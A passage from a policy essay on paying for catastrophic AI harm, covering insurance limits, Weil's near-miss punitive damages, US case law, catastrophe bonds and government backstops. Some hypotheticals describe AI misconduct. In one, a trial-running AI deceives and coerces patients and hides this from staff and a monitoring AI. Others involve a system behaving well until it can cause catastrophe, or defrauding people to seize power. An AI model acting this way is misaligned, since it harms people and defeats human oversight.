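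Past claims could also lead insurers to underestimate the risk. Trout and colleagues estimate that the number of AI incidents relative to use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, although they warn that the data are poor. Over a similar period, the worst incidents became more serious. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths. An insurer that looked only at the incident rate would lower its premiums while the chance of a very large claim was rising.

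Exclusions, which let an insurer refuse to pay for certain losses, can improve safety but leave victims without compensation. If a policy excludes harm caused by a developer that switched off its safeguards, the developer has a strong reason to leave them on. But if the developer switches them off anyway and can't pay, the victims get nothing. As the Texas bonds suggest, the law could require the insurer to pay the victims first and then let it recover the money from the developer.

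Legal scholars disagree about how well insurers regulate safety. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that governments could often leave safety regulation to insurers, because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk and government agencies do not. Courts act only after the harm has happened. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers usually do much less to improve safety than this argument suggests. Inspections are expensive. An insurer that pays for safety research also helps its competitors, and a customer can take its advice and then buy a cheaper policy elsewhere. Strict conditions may annoy customers, and bad safety advice may get the insurer sued.

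Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have since raised similar doubts about AI, citing the disappointing record of cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues are much more hopeful about AI insurance but agree that competition is the main obstacle. They expect insurers to keep their data to themselves unless the industry makes a deliberate effort to share it.

Insurers' efforts to reduce harm have sometimes worked. In the 1970s, rising premiums for anaesthetists in the United States led to a project in which insurers and the profession pooled confidential claims and used them to develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted the practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other advances in medicine probably account for some of that decline. The project also had many accidents to learn from, and nobody wants AI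 catastrophes to become common enough to study in the same way.

Nuclear power is a more relevant example, and a favourable one. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells liability cover to reactor owners, sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and makes recommendations to the owners. Trout argues that the usual obstacles don't arise here, because the pool has no competitors to benefit from its research and the insurance is compulsory, so owners can't go elsewhere. He expects the same for AI catastrophes, since insurers would have to pool their resources to offer any cover.

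The premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, too little to account for much of the pool's influence. Inspections and the owners' fear of losing the plant matter more.

That fear is also behind the industry's own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its customers. The accident at Three Mile Island showed reactor owners that they could lose enormous sums of their own money, most of it uninsured. Owners that join NEIL must also belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, accredits training and shares reports of accidents and near misses. Owners with good results pay lower premiums. Once, after a utility's managers had ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the utility's board and to the NRC. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

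Serious accidents at American reactors have since become much rarer. It's hard to tell how much of this is due to the insurers, because the NRC tightened its rules over the same period. NEIL also insures owners against damage to their own property, which gives them a direct interest in preventing accidents. An AI developer whose model helped terrorists make a bioweapon would not suffer similar damage to its own property. But like reactor owners after Three Mile Island, it might fear that one disaster would turn the public against the whole industry.

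### Cover that rises with a model's capabilities

Weil would link the amount of insurance a company must carry to its model's dangerous capabilities, so a company that makes a chatbot for booking restaurants would not face an absurd requirement of $300 billion. He set out the proposal again in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), a talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

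Suppose a regulator tested every new model for its ability to help design a pathogen or break into a power grid. A model that could do neither might need no special cover, while one that could do both might need the most that insurers would sell. The required amount of cover would depend on how much harm the model could do, and the price per dollar of cover would depend on how well the developer controlled the model. A developer could then reduce its insurance costs by improving its safeguards or removing a dangerous ability.

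The scheme depends on the accuracy of the tests. If a dangerous model seemed harmless in testing, its developer would need little insurance, and its victims would have little to claim. Developers would also have a financial reason to make their models look less capable than they are. An insurer that ran its own tests would catch some of this, but it would have no reason to complain if the regulator set the requirement too low, since it never pays more than the policy's limit.

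### What AI insurers sell in 2026

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover. These are ordinary policies, such as cyber or professional liability insurance, that don't mention AI but may cover harm it causes. Abraham and Sharkey find this reassuring because many victims can already be paid. On the deterrence view, however, it is close to the worst arrangement, because a company pays the same premium whether or not its AI agents are safe.

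Insurers may not realise how much risk they have taken on. In a survey of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, nearly half thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for overseeing AI agents. American consumers filed about 800 lawsuits over AI in 2025, 140% more than the year before, and many insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Those exclusions remove cover that insurers had not priced, but until insurers sell a replacement, victims must rely on whatever the liable company can pay.

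Specialist AI insurance policies are new, and their terms vary. Trout and colleagues think that insurers could offer businesses coverage limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if they share data, agree on standards and test the systems they insure. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the market's growth, although his co-authors include academics and staff at several large insurers.

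Even if that forecast is right, it mostly concerns companies that use frontier models or build products on them, not the models' developers. Three developers supply more than 80% of the models that businesses deploy, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at the model's developer. They expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones.

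These sums are far below what the running example requires. The table assumes strict liability up to the amount of cover and a premium that follows the risk exactly:

| Cover | Fair premium at a 0.2% risk | Fair premium at a 0.1% risk | Most the developer would pay to halve the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $50 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
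| $300 billion | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| $1 trillion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Halving the risk is worth $1 billion to society, but with $5 billion of cover, the developer would pay $5 million for it.

Inspections and conditions have the same limit. An insurer with $5 billion at stake loses the same amount whether the disaster does $5 billion or $1 trillion of damage. It gains no more than $5 million from halving the risk, so it has no reason to insist on a precaution that costs $300 million. It would still insist on cheap precautions, some of which could matter a great deal. For instance, an insurer worried about ordinary data theft might require a developer to lock up its model's files, which would also make it harder for terrorists to steal them.

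Private insurance could give a rich developer more reason to take precautions if the law didn't cap its liability, because the cover would add to what the company already stands to lose. A developer with $236 billion of its own (the earlier estimate for Anthropic) and $50 billion of cover would gain $286 million by halving the risk, nearly enough to justify the $300 million precaution. A developer with $50 billion of its own and the same cover would gain only $100 million.

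If a legislature required $300 billion of cover but insurers would sell only $50 billion, the developer couldn't release the model unless someone else guaranteed the other $250 billion. Weil would accept that outcome for a model that dangerous. A legislature that wanted such models released could require only as much cover as insurers will sell, but it would then need another way to make developers take account of the harm above that amount.

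## Can damages for a near miss stand in for a catastrophe nobody could pay for?

Weil would charge developers in advance for harm that no insurer will cover. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the developer would pay for that harm and for having risked the catastrophe. The developer can afford this because the catastrophe has not happened. In his interview with Filan, Weil compares the idea to criminal law, where attempted murder carries a longer sentence than a beating with no intent to kill, even if the victim survives in both cases.

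### The clinical trial

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from the staff and from a second AI system meant to monitor it. The drug makes 100 patients seriously ill. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million.

The court then considers what else might have gone wrong. Suppose it finds that releasing the system carried the same 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil would add $2 billion in punitive damages, the expected harm from that risk, or $20 million per patient. The system's only goal may have been to finish the trial, but he thinks its developer could not have known it would fail in such a limited way.

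A developer with $50 billion can pay $2 billion in damages but not $1 trillion. If it knew that an incident like this was bound to happen first, it would count the catastrophic risk at its full expected cost of $2 billion rather than at $100 million, and so would be willing to spend $300 million to halve that risk.

### How Weil's formula divides the bill

A system might injure people in several ways, and some of those injuries reveal more about the catastrophic risk than others. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages S that each plaintiff would receive:

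S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for, which is $2 billion in the example.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, here $100,000.
- CT is the total compensable harm from the developer's conduct, here $10 million.
- EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury. It measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when the developer works to prevent injuries of this kind. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
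- EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms.

In the clinical trial the injuries are all alike, so EP/EA is 1 and each patient receives 1% of $2 billion. Suppose the system also injured another 100 patients by miscalculating their doses, again at $100,000 each. Making the system honest might do a lot to prevent a catastrophe (an elasticity of 1), while correcting its arithmetic might do little (0.2). The average elasticity is 0.6, so each deceived patient would receive about $16.7 million and each patient who got the wrong dose about $3.3 million. The developer would still pay $2 billion in total.

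### What if the near miss was unlikely?

Weil defines CT as the total *expected* compensable harm, but later says that estimating it means working out how much harm the system has actually done. These two amounts are equal only if the near miss was certain to happen.

Suppose there was only a 10% chance that the system would injure the 100 patients. The expected compensable harm was then $1 million, although the actual harm was $10 million. The choice between them changes the award tenfold:

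| | CT is the actual harm | CT is the expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of CT | $10 million | $1 million |
| Punitive damages per patient | $20 million | $200 million |
| Total punitive damages | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected payment, at a 10% chance | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Saving from halving the catastrophic risk | $100 million | $1 billion |

If CT is the actual harm, the developer will not spend $300 million to halve the catastrophic risk, because doing so saves it only $100 million. If CT is the expected harm, the formula includes a multiplier of one over the probability, and the precaution is well worth its cost.

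Weil wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, so his formula has to use expected harm. But a jury would then have to estimate how likely the near miss was, as well as how likely the catastrophe was. Actual harm is much easier to measure. A statute based on Weil's formula would need to specify which harm to use, because using actual harm would remove nine-tenths of the incentive in this example.

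### Can the developer pay?

To make the developer bear the whole risk, the award has to equal N divided by the chance of a near miss. The rarer near misses are, the larger the award must be, until the developer can't pay that either. The table shows what two developers would expect to pay in punitive damages, one with $50 billion and one with $236 billion (the earlier estimate for Anthropic):

| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | Expected payment with $50 billion | Expected payment with $236 billion |
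|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 1% | $200 billion | $500 million | $2 billion |
| 0.2% | $1 trillion | $100 million | $472 million |

With a 1% chance of a near miss, the smaller developer still expects to pay $500 million, five times what it expects to lose in the catastrophe itself. That might stop it from releasing the model, but it may not make the developer more careful. Halving the catastrophic risk would reduce the award from $200 billion to $100 billion, and the developer would lose its $50 billion either way.

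The richest developers could probably pay an award of $20 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about that amount as a sum that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of, although Weil puts the largest current policies at around $10 billion. The paper's practical test of whether frontier AI companies are judgment-proof is therefore whether they could pay $20 billion themselves.

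Near-miss damages would also give insurers a much stronger financial reason to prevent catastrophes. An insurer that covers $20 billion of a $1 trillion disaster saves only $20 million on average when the developer halves a 0.2% risk. If the same policy covered a $20 billion near-miss award that the insurer had a 10% chance of having to pay, halving the catastrophic risk would halve the award and save the insurer $1 billion on average. The insurer would then have good reason to insist on a $300 million precaution that halved the risk.

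The method reaches its limit with human extinction. Weil gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, whose developer would owe a millionth of the cost. At the American figure of $10 million per life, eight billion deaths would cost $80 quadrillion, so the developer would owe $80 billion. If the near miss had only a 10% chance of happening, the award would have to be ten times as large, and $800 billion is more than any developer is likely to have available.

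Existing law would produce a very different figure. In almost every American state, a wrongful death suit compensates survivors for their own losses, and nobody can sue for the value of life to the person who died. Weil points out that, taken literally, this rule puts the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero. He doubts that courts would reach that result, but he would change the statutes so that damages include the value of the life itself.

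### What American courts allow

Punitive damages ordinarily require malice or recklessness, which Weil describes as roughly equivalent to very bad negligence. In 2026, according to The American Enterprise, a jury awarded a plaintiff $3 million in punitive damages against Meta and Google, on top of $3 million in compensatory damages, after finding clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A developer that took every known precaution would not owe punitive damages under that test, even if its model was very dangerous. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would therefore allow punitive damages without malice or recklessness. State courts could make this change, but he thinks they probably won't, partly because it would be odd to make it only for AI.

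The US Constitution also limits the size of punitive damages. In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor sued after discovering that BMW had repainted his new car before selling it to him. The jury put his loss at $4,000 and awarded $4 million in punitive damages, which the state's highest court reduced to $2 million. The U.S. Supreme Court found even the reduced award "grossly excessive", at 500 times the harm. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the harm, and the legal penalties for similar misconduct.

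The U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mut. Automobile Ins. Co. v. Campbell* (2003) was stricter. It rejected a $145 million punitive award to a couple whose insurer had mishandled a claim and caused them $1 million of harm. The court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional, and that when compensatory damages are substantial, punitive damages may be limited to the same amount. It also dismissed the economic argument for the multiplier, which was that the insurer would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases.

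Weil's award in the clinical trial is 200 times the compensatory damages, or 2,000 times if CT is the expected harm. If a court allowed only nine times the compensatory damages, punitive damages would be $90 million. At a 10% chance of a near miss, the developer's expected punitive damages would be $9 million, for a risk with an expected cost of $2 billion. Making a catastrophe less likely would not reduce that $9 million unless it also made near misses less likely.

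The court has allowed damages to reflect some harm that never happened. *Gore* explains that in an earlier case, *TXO*, the justices upheld a $10 million award because the defendant's scheme would have done far more damage if it had succeeded. But a later ruling, *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007, reproduced by Justia), makes this much less useful for AI. A smoker's widow had won $79.5 million in punitive damages from a cigarette company. The court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and that the potential harm in cases like *TXO* means potential harm to the plaintiff.

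Nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would not be parties to the lawsuit. If the catastrophe in the example threatened all 340 million Americans equally, the $2 billion of expected harm would come to about $6 per person, or $600 for the 100 patients. A jury can still treat danger to the public as a sign that the developer behaved especially badly, but it cannot add the public's $2 billion to the patients' award.

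A statute would solve some of these problems. Legislators can drop the malice requirement, and Weil thinks a clear law might satisfy the court's concern that defendants should know what penalties they face. Under *Gore*, judges should also give weight to legislatures' views on suitable penalties. But a statute can't override the Constitution, so the *Philip Morris* rule would remain an obstacle. A legislature might do better to create a civil fine for the risk, payable to the state, since the state can represent everyone the system endangered. Either way, politics may be the larger barrier. Weil says legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, though he thinks they might if they were already considering something more drastic, such as a ban on training the most powerful models.

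### A windfall for a hundred patients

Compensating victims is a weak reason to award near-miss damages. Each patient in the trial lost $100,000, and compensatory damages already cover that. Another $20 million, or $200 million, would pay each of them for a catastrophe they did not suffer. Someone made equally ill by an ordinary drug trial would get only $100,000. The award also uses up money that other victims may need. If the same developer later caused a real catastrophe, $20 billion that could have gone to its victims would already have been paid to the 100 patients.

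Split-recovery laws, which some American states already apply to punitive damages, offer a way round this. Weil would send part of the award to an AI safety fund. If the patients kept 25%, the share Iowa's law left to some plaintiffs, they would get $5 billion of a $20 billion award. Even 1% would give them $2 million each, which is enough reason to sue. A legislature that wanted to compensate victims could instead save the rest for those harmed in a future catastrophe.

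Giving patients a small share of the award creates a new problem if they can settle privately with the developer. Suppose the patients would keep 1% of a $20 billion award, or $200 million in total. The developer could offer them $1 billion to drop the case. They would get five times as much, the developer would save $19 billion, and the fund would get nothing. If developers expected to settle on such terms, their expected cost from a 10% chance of a near miss would be $100 million instead of $2 billion. The state would therefore need a say in any settlement.

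### Will there be enough near misses?

Near-miss damages can't work if developers expect a system to do no harm before it causes a catastrophe. Filan worries that the most capable systems will fail this way. A system clever enough to cause a catastrophe may also be clever enough to behave well until it can succeed.

Weil replies that a dangerous system might still reveal itself early. Its goals might not extend beyond its current task, so it would have no reason to avoid being caught afterwards, as in the clinical trial. Or it might defraud people online to raise money, then try to seize more power and fail. He adds that the threat of damages could work even if no near miss happened, as long as developers thought one was likely. But he concedes that developers and their insurers may take too much risk if they are confident that near misses won't happen.

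The incident figures from Trout, Koyejo and colleagues don't show how common near misses are. Incidents fell by an estimated 80% relative to use, but the total number still rose if use grew more than fivefold in that time.

Most of these incidents probably reveal little about catastrophic risk. An airline chatbot that invents a refund policy does not show that a similar model could help start a pandemic. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* discusses more relevant possibilities, such as coding agents that break into critical systems. Even then, no one can sue until someone has suffered a loss. If a lab's own testers stop a dangerous system, or the police stop a bioweapon plot before anyone is hurt, there may be no plaintiff. Probably only a small fraction of near misses will therefore lead to a lawsuit.

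### Preventing the small failures but not the large one

Weil accepts that developers might respond to the threat of damages by eliminating near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. In the clinical trial, a developer might train its system never to lie to patients but leave it just as likely to deceive people when more was at stake.

Suppose a developer could spend $20 million to halve the chance of a near miss, from 10% to 5%, without changing the catastrophic risk. If CT is the actual harm, the award stays at $2 billion and the developer's expected payment falls from $200 million to $100 million, even though a catastrophe is no less likely. If CT is the expected harm, the award doubles to $40 billion, the expected payment stays at $2 billion and the developer gains almost nothing.

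This defence fails once the award exceeds what the developer can pay. If the developer halved the chance of a near miss again, to 2.5%, the award would need to be $80 billion. A developer with $50 billion would then expect to pay $1.25 billion rather than $2 billion, so suppressing small failures would become profitable again. If it eliminated near misses, it would never pay punitive damages.

A developer could also hide near misses instead of preventing them. If an engineer finds evidence of one, the company may face a $20 billion liability, so it has a strong reason not to investigate further. Lawsuits by injured patients would expose some of these cases, but the threat of such large damages could make developers less willing to share what they learn about their systems' failures.

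### Can a jury estimate the risk?

A jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, on a subject where experts disagree widely. Weil suggests using safety tests to break the question down. For each way a catastrophe might come about, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system was capable of causing it, and another the chance that a capable system would do so. If those chances were 20% and 1%, the risk from that route would be 0.2%. Adding up the expected harm from every route the tests covered would give a minimum for N.

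The jury should use only what the developer knew, or should have known, when it trained or released the system. The near miss can suggest which dangers to examine, but Weil says it should not change the estimates of how likely those dangers were. This weakens his claim that juries would know more than regulators, who have to judge the risk before anything has gone wrong. The jury knows how the system failed, but can use that knowledge only to work out what a reasonable developer would have foreseen.

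The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more mechanical rule to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Punitive damages would rise by a set formula according to how many warning signs on a checklist the accident matched. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and notes that many of the warning signs are matters of degree. He would accept a fixed formula that tracked the risk well and was easy to apply, but he doesn't think anyone has found one yet.

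Weil also argues that juries need to be right only on average, since developers respond to the damages they expect. But this holds only if developers can pay the highest awards. Suppose the right award is $20 billion, but nine juries in ten award nothing and the tenth awards $200 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $50 billion would pay only $5 billion on average. Large errors therefore weaken deterrence even when juries are right on average.

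Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that such an indirect and noisy signal would make developers much more careful. He expects courts' estimates to be improvised and inconsistent, and warns that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. Weil responds to worries about estimation by arguing that every policy for reducing AI risk, including regulation and subsidies, depends on some estimate of that risk. This is true, but regulators don't usually have to defend their estimates against an opponent with $20 billion at stake.

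Another advantage of lawyers over safety research is that a developer pays most of their fees only if a near miss occurs. Suppose spending $1 billion on a legal defence would halve the chance of losing the case. With a 10% chance of a near miss, the defence has an expected cost of $100 million and cuts expected damages from $2 billion to $1 billion. The $300 million precaution would then save the developer $500 million rather than $1 billion, and would still be worth buying. But if the lawyers could cut the chance of losing to a quarter of what it was, the precaution would save only $250 million and the developer would skip it. Trout would instead have the government charge developers a fee for the risk before they train a model, whether or not a near miss happens.

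## Who should stand behind losses that no company or insurer can pay?

In the running example, a developer with $50 billion causes a $1 trillion disaster, leaving $950 billion of victims' losses that it can't pay. Private insurers would cover very little of that. Several proposals would raise the money from rival developers, investors or the government. They differ in how much reaches the victims, and in whether they give the developer any more reason to spend $300 million on a precaution that halves its 0.2% risk of causing the disaster. Without such a scheme, the precaution reduces the developer's expected liability by $50 million.

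### Making rival developers pay

Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot. He calls this shared residual liability and models it on the state guaranty funds that pay out when an American insurer becomes insolvent. Reactor owners already share the cost of a nuclear accident, but in equal parts. Friedman would base each developer's share on how risky it is, using a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, also charges banks according to their risk.

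Suppose the developer has four rivals with $100 billion each. After the disaster they would hand over everything, and victims would receive $450 billion instead of $50 billion, but more than half the loss would remain unpaid and the whole industry would be bankrupt. The rivals might also raise much less than $400 billion, because investors would probably lose faith in every AI company at once.

The responsible developer still loses only its own $50 billion, so the precaution still saves it only $50 million. It will take extra care only if its rivals press it to. If the developer halves its risk, the four rivals together save $400 million in expected payments, so they could give it the missing $250 million and still save $150 million. But each rival saves only $100 million, so none of them would pay the $250 million alone.

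Friedman expects developers to reach agreements of this kind. They might commit to common safety practices and outside audits, or share tools for controlling AI systems. No company has much reason to develop such tools alone, because others can easily copy them. He would exempt these agreements from antitrust law to remove any doubt that they are legal. The harder problem is that rivals would need to see inside each other's labs, which companies in a race have strong reasons to prevent. Rich developers could also cite the shared risk as a reason to keep small competitors out of the market.

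A developer might take less care if it expected rivals to pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main answer to this moral hazard is an exhaustion threshold, under which the rivals pay nothing until the responsible developer has run out of money. The developer then has as much to lose as it does today. If the rivals instead started paying once it had lost $20 billion, the precaution would save it only $20 million.

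Friedman still considers lower thresholds, because a bankrupt developer might have been close to a safety breakthrough, and a less scrupulous company might take over its staff and technology. He suggests that the developer could then repay its rivals over time. He also notes that judgment-proof companies already create moral hazard at the public's expense. His scheme would move that cost to other AI companies, giving them more reason to watch rivals they considered more reckless.

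The formula for the shares is less convincing. It uses computing power, model size and revenue, which measure how big a developer is and don't change when it takes precautions. A developer that became safer would owe just as much for a rival's disaster as before, unless the formula also included something like the results of safety audits.

### A mutual owned by the developers

Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers form a mutual insurer like the one American reactor owners set up after Three Mile Island. The same companies would pay as under shared residual liability, but they would pay premiums in advance. The mutual could inspect its members, set conditions for cover, and fund safety research that all of them would use.

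Developers probably won't form a mutual without a push. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout reports, based on conversations with insurers, that a few might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the policy limit. That is 30 to 50 times the fair price of a 0.2% risk. He expects that insurers won't offer cover much above $500 million.

Trout would require the few leading developers to carry around $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes. He would not let them use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. If they failed to form a mutual, the government could force ordinary insurers into a joint underwriting association, a pool that would have to offer the cover. Trout expects the pool to charge much more than a mutual, which gives developers a reason to form one.

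A $2 billion policy would pay for 0.2% of the $1 trillion disaster. At a fair premium, halving the risk would save the developer only $2 million a year, so a mutual could improve safety mainly through its inspections and research. It would also be a fragile source of money for victims, because a mutual with five members can't spread one large claim across thousands of customers' premiums as an ordinary insurer can.

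### Selling the risk to investors

Insurers already sell some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. Reti and Weil propose the same for AI in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). Investors would put money into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a high return. If a disaster met the bond's definition, the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it. Victims would not have to rely on the developer, which might be bankrupt by then.

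The amounts of cover are small, however. Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want an extra return of four to six times that because the risk is so uncertain, so the coupon would be 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support between $350 million and $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which is at most 0.5% of the loss in the running example.

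Reti and Weil would raise or lower each developer's coupon according to an independent index of its safety practices. But a developer that halved a $10 million coupon would save $5 million, far too little to pay for the precaution. The bonds' price might still be informative. If nobody would buy them at a plausible price, Reti and Weil argue, the risk may be higher than developers or regulators have assumed. Trout and colleagues doubt that the price would be informative, because developers know much more about their models than investors do, and somebody would first have to do the expensive work of assessing the risk.

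It is also hard to define the event that releases the money. Reti and Weil discuss three options:

- A court award is accurate, but victims might wait years for it.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, allows faster payment but may not match the harm.
- A total for losses across the industry avoids arguments about which company was to blame, but it weakens each company's reason to be careful.

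They suggest a combination in which a measurable event puts the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), catastrophe bonds for AI have not appeared because there is no accepted measurable trigger. A model provider's outage, for example, may be a poor guide to how much insurers' customers have lost.

### A free government backstop

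Only a government could raise most of the missing $950 billion. *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (Webel, 2022) describes the backstop that the United States already has for terrorism. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers generally covered terrorism without charging extra. The attacks cost them more than $50 billion in today's money. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, largely withdrew from terrorism cover, and ordinary insurers followed.

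The insurers' retreat also hurt businesses that had suffered no damage, because some lenders would not finance a building without terrorism cover. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion, including $56 billion for lost lives and property. They attribute most of the cost to fear and think the insurers' retreat made it worse. But Webel calls the evidence that a lack of insurance harmed the economy largely anecdotal.

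Congress responded in 2002 with a programme that splits the cost of future attacks between insurers and the government. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, which can decline it. After a large enough attack, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its annual premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The government pays 80% of the losses above that. Neither the government nor the insurers have to pay for total losses beyond $100 billion.

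Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. After small and medium-sized attacks, the Treasury must add a surcharge to business insurance policies to recover 140% of what it spent. Suppose an attack causes $20 billion of insured losses and the affected insurers' deductibles total $5 billion. The government pays 80% of the other $15 billion, or $12 billion, and later collects $16.8 billion. It must recover less after larger attacks, and after the largest it doesn't have to recover anything.

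About 78% of insured businesses bought terrorism cover in 2019, so the programme has kept insurance available. As of June 2026 it had never had to pay a claim, according to Congressman Mike Flood's office in *House Passes Congressman Flood’s Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026), so no one knows how quickly it would pay victims.

There is some evidence that the free protection has made insurers less careful. *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2011) compared the terrorism cover that American insurers sold with their property cover, which has no federal backstop, and found that they spread their terrorism risks much less widely. Michel-Kerjan and Raschky call this "tentative evidence for moral hazard". They studied how insurers chose their risks, not whether the owners of insured buildings spent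 less on security.

If lawmakers were relying on insurers to inspect AI developers, careless insurers would be a serious problem. An insurer with a 0.2% chance of paying out a $50 billion policy saves $50 million on average if the developer halves that risk. If the government covered 80% of the claim without charging the insurer, the insurer would save only $10 million and would have less reason to insist on precautions.

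Flat charges are little better. The government used to charge nuclear operators for its promise to pay, but Trout notes that the fee was a fixed rate multiplied by the plant's maximum power output. An operator could reduce the fee by building a smaller reactor, but not by running it more safely. The American fund for oil spills gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. Trout thinks funds like this produce the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance and make sense only alongside strict regulation.

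The best defence of the terrorism programme is that taxpayers would probably pay for losses even without it. Claims Journal's *RAND Study Finds Taxpayers, Policyholders Benefit from Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2007) describes research that found taxpayers did better with the programme than without it, after counting the aid a government would give to uninsured people and businesses. R Street's *‘Moral hazard’ isn’t a good reason to end TRIA* similarly argues that Congress has already set an enormous precedent by paying for terrorism losses, so bringing more private money into the programme would be better than abolishing it right away.

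### Why governments end up paying anyway

Nobody would believe a government that announced it would never pay for an AI disaster. If a disaster left a million people homeless, refusing to help them would be cruel and politically ruinous, whatever ministers had promised. Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma. Trout concludes that the government is always an implicit insurer and that it usually fails to charge for this insurance.

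The government can help victims without making developers less careful. A developer that loses its whole $50 billion is no better off if the government pays the other $950 billion. If the government pays victims in full, it can take over their legal claims and collect the $50 billion from the developer. Rescuing the developer, however, would weaken its incentive to prevent harm. If its owners expected a rescue to leave them with $30 billion, they would have only $20 billion at stake, and the precaution would save them $20 million instead of $50 million.

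After a disaster, a government might save an AI developer to prevent a financial crisis, as governments saved banks in 2008. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the return on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, since the launch of ChatGPT. A law could promise help to victims and rule out help to shareholders, but a government would find it hard to keep shareholders out of a rescue.

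### Charging for the backstop in advance

Trout would require developers to pay a fee for each large training run, equal to the expected cost of the losses the government would cover. In the example, the government covers the $950 billion above the developer's assets, so at a 0.2% risk the fee is $1.9 billion. The precaution halves the fee, saving the developer $950 million. The developer also saves $50 million on its own expected losses, so its total saving is $1 billion, which equals the precaution's value to society.

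The table compares the proposals, assuming that premiums, coupons and fees follow the risk exactly and that the government pays victims in full:

| Scheme | Who pays beyond the developer's $50 billion | Victims receive | Precaution saves the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | $50 billion | $50 million |
| Shared residual liability | Four rivals, afterwards | $450 billion | $50 million |
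| Mutual with $2 billion of cover | Members, in advance | $52 billion | $52 million |
| Catastrophe bond of $500 million | Investors, in advance | $50.5 billion | $55 million |
| Free government backstop | Taxpayers, afterwards | $1 trillion | $50 million |
| Backstop with a risk-priced fee | The developer in advance, taxpayers afterwards | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

The fee also discourages training models that aren't worth the risk. A developer that expected to earn $200 million from this one would no longer train it.

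Trout would spend the fees on safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to those with many supporters. Under the formula he recommends, a project that got $4 million from one developer would receive no extra money, while one that got $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million. A legislator who cared mainly about compensation would save the fees for victims instead. But it would take 500 fees of $1.9 billion to pay for one such disaster, so victims would still depend on the government's ability to borrow.

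Everything depends on estimating the risk. Trout would survey experts every year, including the developers' own, and pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It works like this:

1. Each expert chooses an answer, such as a 0.2% chance of disaster.
2. Each expert also predicts how many of the others will choose each answer.
3. The government compares the actual share of experts who chose each answer with the share they predicted on average.
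4. Experts earn more if their answer was more common than predicted. They also earn something for predicting the others' answers well.

| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Actual divided by predicted | Effect on pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 50% | 40% | 0.8 | Lower |
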